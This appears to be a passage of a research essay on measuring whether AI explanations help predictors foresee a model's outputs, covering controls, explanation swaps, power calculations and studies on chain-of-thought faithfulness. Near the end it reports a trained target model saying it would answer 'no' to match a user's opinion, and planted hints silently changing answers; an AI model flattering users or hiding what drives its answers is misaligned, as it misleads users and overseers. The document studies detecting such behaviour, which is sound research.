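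In the Casablanca case, the follow-up about pork belly is a disagreement item for anyone who thinks pork belly is hard to find there. If GPT-4 had answered "yes", it would have been an agreement item, and an ordinary reader could have predicted the answer without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial edits by pairing real records that differ in at most two features, such as a heart patient's age. This makes the follow-ups realistic, but a doctor may well revise her own diagnosis for the older patient, as the model does.

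### Controls, from weakest to strongest

The table lists five controls in rough order of strength. The first four compare the real explanation with something else, and the last separates the scores by item type.

| Control | What a gain would rule out | What could still produce a gain |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | That people would have done as well anyway | Plausibility or help with the task |
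| Placebo | That anything resembling an explanation would do | Help with the task, or a placebo that is less convincing |
| Explanation of a different answer | That background facts alone are enough | The plausibility of the real explanation |
| Another model's explanation of the same answer | That any good argument for the answer would do | Differences in quality between the explanations |
| Separate scores for disagreement items | That people only project more | A general sense of where models go wrong |

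A placebo has to be as convincing as the real explanation. An explanation borrowed from another item, as in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, may mention things obviously absent from the current item, and people will then ignore it. Researchers can have a separate group rate how convincing the real explanations and the placebos are, then keep only the pairs with similar ratings.

Explanations of a different answer work best as a control when some of the answers are sensible and others are silly. If the model justifies only answers that participants find absurd, the control will be easy to beat, as in the check by Chen and colleagues.

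An explanation from another model can contain the same background facts and an equally good argument, so it is the hardest of these alternatives to outperform. It should come from a model that gave the same answer, as Mayne and colleagues required. But this comparison can be too strict if the two models decide in the same way, because an accurate explanation of one would also be accurate for the other. Researchers can check this by using test items where the two models give different outputs. A participant who has learned about the target model in particular should predict its output rather than the other model's.

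The most direct safeguard is to score disagreement items separately. In the example, doing so shows that A lowers accuracy on these items from 30% to 15%, while B raises it to 70%. Researchers should also report scores on agreement items, in case the explanation only makes people doubt the model everywhere. They can also combine the controls by using only disagreement items to compare a real explanation with another model's.

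Measuring accuracy on disagreement items requires a lot of data when disagreement is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 30% to 45% on these items, a study needs about 163 predictions of them in each group, and more if each person makes several. That means collecting about 1,630 predictions per group in total if agreement is 90%, or about 326 if it is 50%.

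## When a language model takes the participant's place

A study that needs more than a thousand predictions in each group is expensive to run with people, so many recent studies use a language model instead. This model, the predictor, reads what a human participant would read and predicts what the target model will output.

Like a person, the predictor may solve the task itself and assume that the target will give the same answer. Its own-answer baseline is the share of items on which the two models agree, and capable models often agree because both are right. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the target is right on 95% of the items, and everyone's mistakes are independent. A person who is right on 80% of the items agrees with the target on 77% of them. A predictor that is right on 95% agrees with it on 90.5%. If both always predict their own answers, the predictor outscores the person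 by 13.5 points without knowing anything more about the target.

An explanation can also improve predictions by including a fact that corrects the predictor's own answer, as in the Casablanca example. Researchers can swap the explanations to find out how much of the improvement comes from such corrections.

### Swapping explanations

The predictor predicts the target's answers first without explanations, then with the target's own explanations, and then with explanations that another model wrote. Suppose its accuracy is 60%, 80% and 78%, respectively. The other model had no access to how the target reached its answers, yet its explanations raise accuracy by 18 points, compared with 20 for the target's own. Most of the gain must therefore come from something that both sets of explanations contain, probably information about the task. Only the remaining two points may depend on the explanations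 being the target's own.

Hong and Roth used this control in their study of models' reasoning about short passages. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes questions the passages don't answer. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. The targets were three small open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the predictor was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The predictor was given a target's answer to one question, with or without the target's step-by-step reasoning, and predicted the target's answer to the other. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the target's answer exactly, apart from trivial differences in formatting.

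Each row of this table keeps the target model fixed and changes the reasoning. This is fairer than comparing the effect of one model's reasoning on different targets, because accuracy at predicting Mistral was harder to improve, whichever model's reasoning was used. In a comparison across targets, Mistral's reasoning would seem to improve predictions of other models (by 20.4 points) more than predictions of Mistral (18.4). The same problem affects the estimate that about three-quarters of the gain from Llama's reasoning carries over to other models, which comes from comparing a 24.0-point gain in predicting Llama with an average gain of 18.2 points in predicting the other two.

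| Target model | Llama's reasoning | Mistral's reasoning | Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | +19.0 | +22.8 |
| Mistral | +16.3 | +18.4 | +17.4 |
| Qwen | +20.1 | +21.8 | +22.3 |

Each target's own reasoning helped most, with an average gain of 21.5 points. Another model's reasoning produced an average gain of 19.6 points, about nine-tenths as much.

The predictor's prompts may explain why so much survived. Hong and Roth say in their general description of the test that the predictor sees the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the questions, the target's answer and the explanation. If GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, any competent model's reasoning would have helped it with questions like the one about the Office of Eastern Medicine.

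A control with random sentences also suggests that the explanations were passing on the contents of the passage. Hong and Roth told the predictor that Llama had mainly relied on a particular sentence. Accuracy rose by 16.9 points when an attribution method had picked the sentence, and still rose by 4.5 points when they picked it at random, although the explanation then reflected nothing about Llama. Passing on the passage can't explain the results fully, though, because short justifications that the models wrote after answering also drew on it but added only 3 to 4.5 points. Giving the predictor the passage from the start would show how much the reasoning helps a predictor that can already do the task.

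### What the last two points could be

The two points lost in the swap may reflect real differences between the targets. For example, a model's reasoning might show how readily the model declines to answer when the passage is unclear. That would be more useful for predicting this model than for predicting one that always guesses.

But a mismatch between the answer and the reasoning could produce the same result. Hong and Roth do not describe limiting the swaps to models that gave the same answer to the first question. If Llama answered "1263" and Qwen declined to answer, the predictor would see Llama's answer beside Qwen's reasons for declining. That conflict could lower the predictor's accuracy even if Llama's own reasoning contained nothing distinctive about Llama.

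Some of the differences may also be due to chance. If two sets of reasoning led to different results on 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.9 points. When Llama was the target, the gap between Llama's reasoning and Qwen's was 1.2 points, about 1.3 times that standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

Hong and Roth give another reason to think that the reasoning contains more than leaked answers. They trained a small language model to imitate each target, then tested it without explanations. Training on the target's reasoning as well as its answers improved the imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. Leaked answers can't easily explain this improvement, but practice at the task can, because a small model that learns to reason through a passage will read passages better and so match any competent model more often.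 Training it on another model's reasoning would show how much of the improvement was specific to the target.

### Predicting decisions about real records

Mayne and colleagues had 18 target models make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, about 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Five language models, acting as predictors, each saw a case, the target's decision on it and a similar case. They predicted the target's decision on the similar case with and without the target's explanation of its first decision. The researchers matched the answers before swapping explanations.

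The main measure was the normalised gain, the rescaled gain mentioned in the previous section:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, a net reduction in errors of 34.7%. This reduction, called the normalised gain, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the 18 targets.

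A normalised gain of 100% is usually impossible because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. For one target, Qwen 3 32B, a predictor who knew its most common answer to every question would have achieved 77.8%. Its explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, so its inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

For the swap, Mayne and colleagues used explanations from models outside the target's family that had made the same decision as the target about the first case. They used the three strongest models from each family, and no predictor came from the same family as the target or the model that wrote the explanation. The table gives the normalised gains and the share of each that remained after the swap.

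| Target's family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations did better in every family, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the advantage is small. With a starting accuracy of about 71%, it is between half a percentage point and a little over one.

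One case shows what this extra information can be. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of factors, including her low salary and entry-level job. In the similar case, the employee had more education and had been there longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new decision when given its own explanation, but all five got it wrong when given Claude's. Both explanations gave sensible reasons why someone might leave, but only GPT-5.2's reflected what influenced its decision.

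### Sticking with the first answer

Two explanations of the same decision share facts about the task, but both also give reasons in favor of that decision. Those reasons could make the predictor more likely to predict the same decision again.

This would have helped in the study by Mayne and colleagues because the predictors forecast too many changes. When the target's decision stayed the same from one case to the next, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Mayne and colleagues credit the explanations with correcting a systematic error, but an instruction to expect fewer changes might have corrected much of it too.

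For one predictor, Qwen3-32B, explanations raised accuracy by 18.4 points on pairs where the target's decision stayed the same, and by 11.9 points overall. If about 65% of the pairs were of that kind, they would account for the entire gain, and the explanations would not have helped when the decision changed. If fewer were, the explanations must have helped with changed decisions too. Reporting accuracy separately for changed and unchanged decisions would show which was the case.

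Similarly, some of the 6% to 15% of explanations counted as misleading all five predictors may not have misled them. Mayne and colleagues counted every pair on which all five were wrong after reading the explanation, but some of the predictors may have been wrong before reading it. If the predictors share an answer that the target doesn't give, and all of them project that answer onto the target, they will all be wrong even if the explanation has no effect on them.

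The smallest targets, Qwen 3 0.6B and Gemma 3 1B, had the highest shares. They may write worse explanations, but their decisions probably also differ most from the predictors' own. In the breast cancer data, such failures were 1.8 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. Radiation lowers the risk of recurrence, but doctors may give it to patients whose risk is higher, so a predictor has to infer whether the target treats it as a sign of lower or higher risk and may default to its own judgment. Counting only the pairs that the predictors got right without the explanation would isolate the cases in which the explanation caused the error.

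### Why a model's own explanation helps more

Mayne and colleagues attribute the small advantage of models' own explanations to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outsider can't get from its inputs and outputs. Part of the advantage could come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which it can consult when explaining itself. That reasoning can't be the only source, because the Gemma models don't write any, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept an advantage when theirs was switched off. In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about themselves during training, without being able to observe their own decision-making.

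Similarity is another possible cause. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted other models better the more alike they were. Being the same model gave no further benefit. If explanations work the same way, GPT-5.2 explains itself best because no other model is as similar to it. The swaps could not test this, since every replacement came from a different family. A first test would be to swap explanations between two models of the same family and see whether the advantage shrinks.

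An explanation that works through similarity is still informative about the target for someone who wants to predict it. But the prediction scores don't show that the model introspected and reported what it found.

### Scenarios without a correct answer

The normalised gain ranged across datasets from 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses to 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The advantage of a model's own explanation was also smallest for the dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues note that earlier work found models less faithful on ethical questions. Another possible reason is that explanations of dilemmas may contain fewer useful facts, because nothing the predictor could learn about the task would give it the right answer.

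An earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), consists entirely of questions like this. The researchers point out that an "explanation" which merely teaches calculus would help a predictor guess the answers of any model that usually gets calculus right. To prevent this, they wrote yes-or-no questions without objective answers, on 12 topics such as moral dilemmas, hiring and power-seeking by AI. One asks whether a doctor with limited supplies should save an injured pianist or a group of convicted criminals.

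Each scenario had five blanks, which the researchers filled with different phrases to produce hundreds of versions. They kept the scenarios where a simple statistical model predicted the answers least accurately. The test versions included phrases that did not appear in the examples, so the predictor could not succeed just by finding a near match.

The targets were two language models, both very small by current standards. For each test question, GPT-4 received ten similar questions with the target's probability of answering "yes" to each, and estimated that probability for the test question. Only the ten examples came with explanations, so the explanations could not reveal the target's answer to the test question. Mills and colleagues tried four kinds of explanation: similar questions with a different answer, the target's own written reasons, and two kinds of lists of important words, each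 chosen by a different method.

They scored the estimates by KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with zero being a perfect match. Without explanations, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for one target and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it averaged 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, depending on the explanation method, so no method reliably helped.

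GPT-4 can use a good explanation in this format. Mills and colleagues replaced the target with a simple formula that gave each blank a numerical score and a weight. Telling GPT-4 the weights and the scores of the phrases in the examples reduced its divergence from 0.54 to 0.16. The explanations of the real models therefore seem to have lacked useful information, at least in a form that GPT-4 could apply to new cases.

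When a question has no correct answer, an explanation can teach less about the task, but a predictor can still project its own answer onto the target. GPT-4 presumably has its own answer about the pianist, just as people have their own answers about how much money to give away. If GPT-4's answer resembles the target's, it can predict the target correctly by projecting.

### Training models to be easier to predict

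Once a simulation test runs automatically, researchers can also use it to train the model being predicted. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for step-by-step reasoning that helped a predictor foresee their answers to related questions. If the predictor can succeed by knowing the task, the training may reward reasoning that teaches the predictor the task.

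Hase and Potts used two safeguards. They had a language model write the related questions, trying up to ten times per item to get a question on which the target and the predictor gave different answers (a disagreement item for the predictor). They also gave extra weight to cases in which the predictor was right with the reasoning and wrong without it.

The safeguards reduce the reward for projection, but the target can still earn a reward by supplying information about the task. Suppose the target has learned that a mineral is magnetic and the predictor hasn't. They answer a related question differently, so the question passes the filter. If the target's reasoning mentions the magnetism, the predictor corrects its own answer, which then matches the target's. The target earns the reward without revealing how it reaches its answers. A stricter scheme would reward the reasoning only when it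 helped the predictor more than another model's reasoning for the same answer did.

On these related questions, training raised the predictor's accuracy by only about two points. On two of the four main datasets, the improvement came from changes in the target's answers, which became easier to predict even without the reasoning. On the other two, the reasoning's contribution grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. Training did not improve accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, where questions on which the two models disagreed were much harder to find.

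The method worked far better with planted hints. Hase and Potts added a line to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and had the predictor work out what the target would answer without that line. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor detected 12% of the answers that the hint had changed. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

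The useful information here is about the target model. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. After training, the target wrote that such behaviour is usually considered unacceptable, but that it would answer "no" to fit her opinion. A predictor can infer that the target would have answered "yes" if she had not given her opinion. The predictor could not learn from another model's view of the doughnut whether the target changes its answers to match users' opinions.

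### Whether language-model predictors project

No published study appears to have recorded a language-model predictor's own answers and reported its accuracy separately on agreement and disagreement items. None seems to have compared people and language models on disagreement items either. There is only indirect evidence that predictors assume other models will answer as they do.

Some of the evidence for projection comes from a version of the test in which Mayne and colleagues showed predictors only the new case, without the target's decision on a similar one. The predictors did poorly with Qwen 3 0.6B, which gave nearly the same answer to everything. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to Qwen behaving least like the predictors themselves. Projection would lead to poor predictions here, but so would any reasonable guess about how a model behaves, since few people would expect one to give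 nearly the same answer to every question.

Mills and colleagues also used a formula as a target. When GPT-4 saw examples of the formula's outputs without explanations, its predictions were worse than always predicting the average output (0.54 against 0.41). With real language models as targets, its predictions were better than the average. Mills and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learns more easily from examples of language models' behaviour. Projection is another possible explanation, because GPT-4's own view of a job applicant is some guide to another language model's view but not to an arbitrary formula's output.

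Hase and Potts, by contrast, found that their predictor was typically right on about 75% of the related questions at the start of training, although they had tried to select questions on which its own answer differed from the target's. On two-answer questions where the models did disagree, a predictor that always projected its own answer would score zero. Either the selection often failed, or the predictor was using the target's first answer and reasoning to predict an answer other than its own.

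Studies in which language models predict people offer more direct comparisons. *People will agree what I think* (2024) found that language models show the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's opinion. The effect was strongest when prompts supplied supporting information and asked for no reasoning, and weakest when they supplied opposing information and asked for step-by-step reasoning. An explanation that argues for the answer the predictor already favours resembles the prompts that produced the strongest effect.

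Language models also struggle to predict people who know less than they do. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), one model solved 92.4% of a set of mathematics questions but predicted only 66.3% of students' wrong answers. Another solved 74.1% and predicted 40.6%. The questions students got wrong are disagreement items whenever the model knows the right answer, though wrong answers are also harder to guess because there are many of them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models kept solving problems correctly even when told to answer as a weaker student would. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls this competence leakage. A predictor with the same problem would do badly whenever a less capable target made a mistake that the predictor would not make.

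Mills and colleagues compared human and machine predictors, though not by item type. Ten people and GPT-4 made predictions from the same 1,848 prompts. GPT-4 was more accurate on almost every topic, and overall, no type of explanation clearly helped either GPT-4 or the people. On hiring decisions, however, the targets' written reasons and the lists of important words helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 may have already agreed with the target on those questions and had little left to learn, but this can't be checked without the people's and GPT-4's own answers to the questions.

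Collecting a predictor's own answers is easier when the predictor is a language model than when it is a person. A researcher can ask the model to do the task in a separate conversation, so it can't remember its answer when predicting. Mayne and colleagues may already have most of the data they need, because four of their five predictors were also target models, so they had already decided the same cases themselves. Comparing those decisions with the other targets' would give an own-answer baseline for each of the four and show which pairs were disagreement items.

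Large samples are also easier to get with a language model. If the model agrees with the target on 95% of items, a test needs about 3,260 items to include the 163 disagreements per group from the earlier calculation, which is a modest number for a language model. But a person may well agree with the target on many of the items where the model disagrees. To learn whether an explanation helps people where they disagree with the target, a researcher still has to ask people for their own answers.
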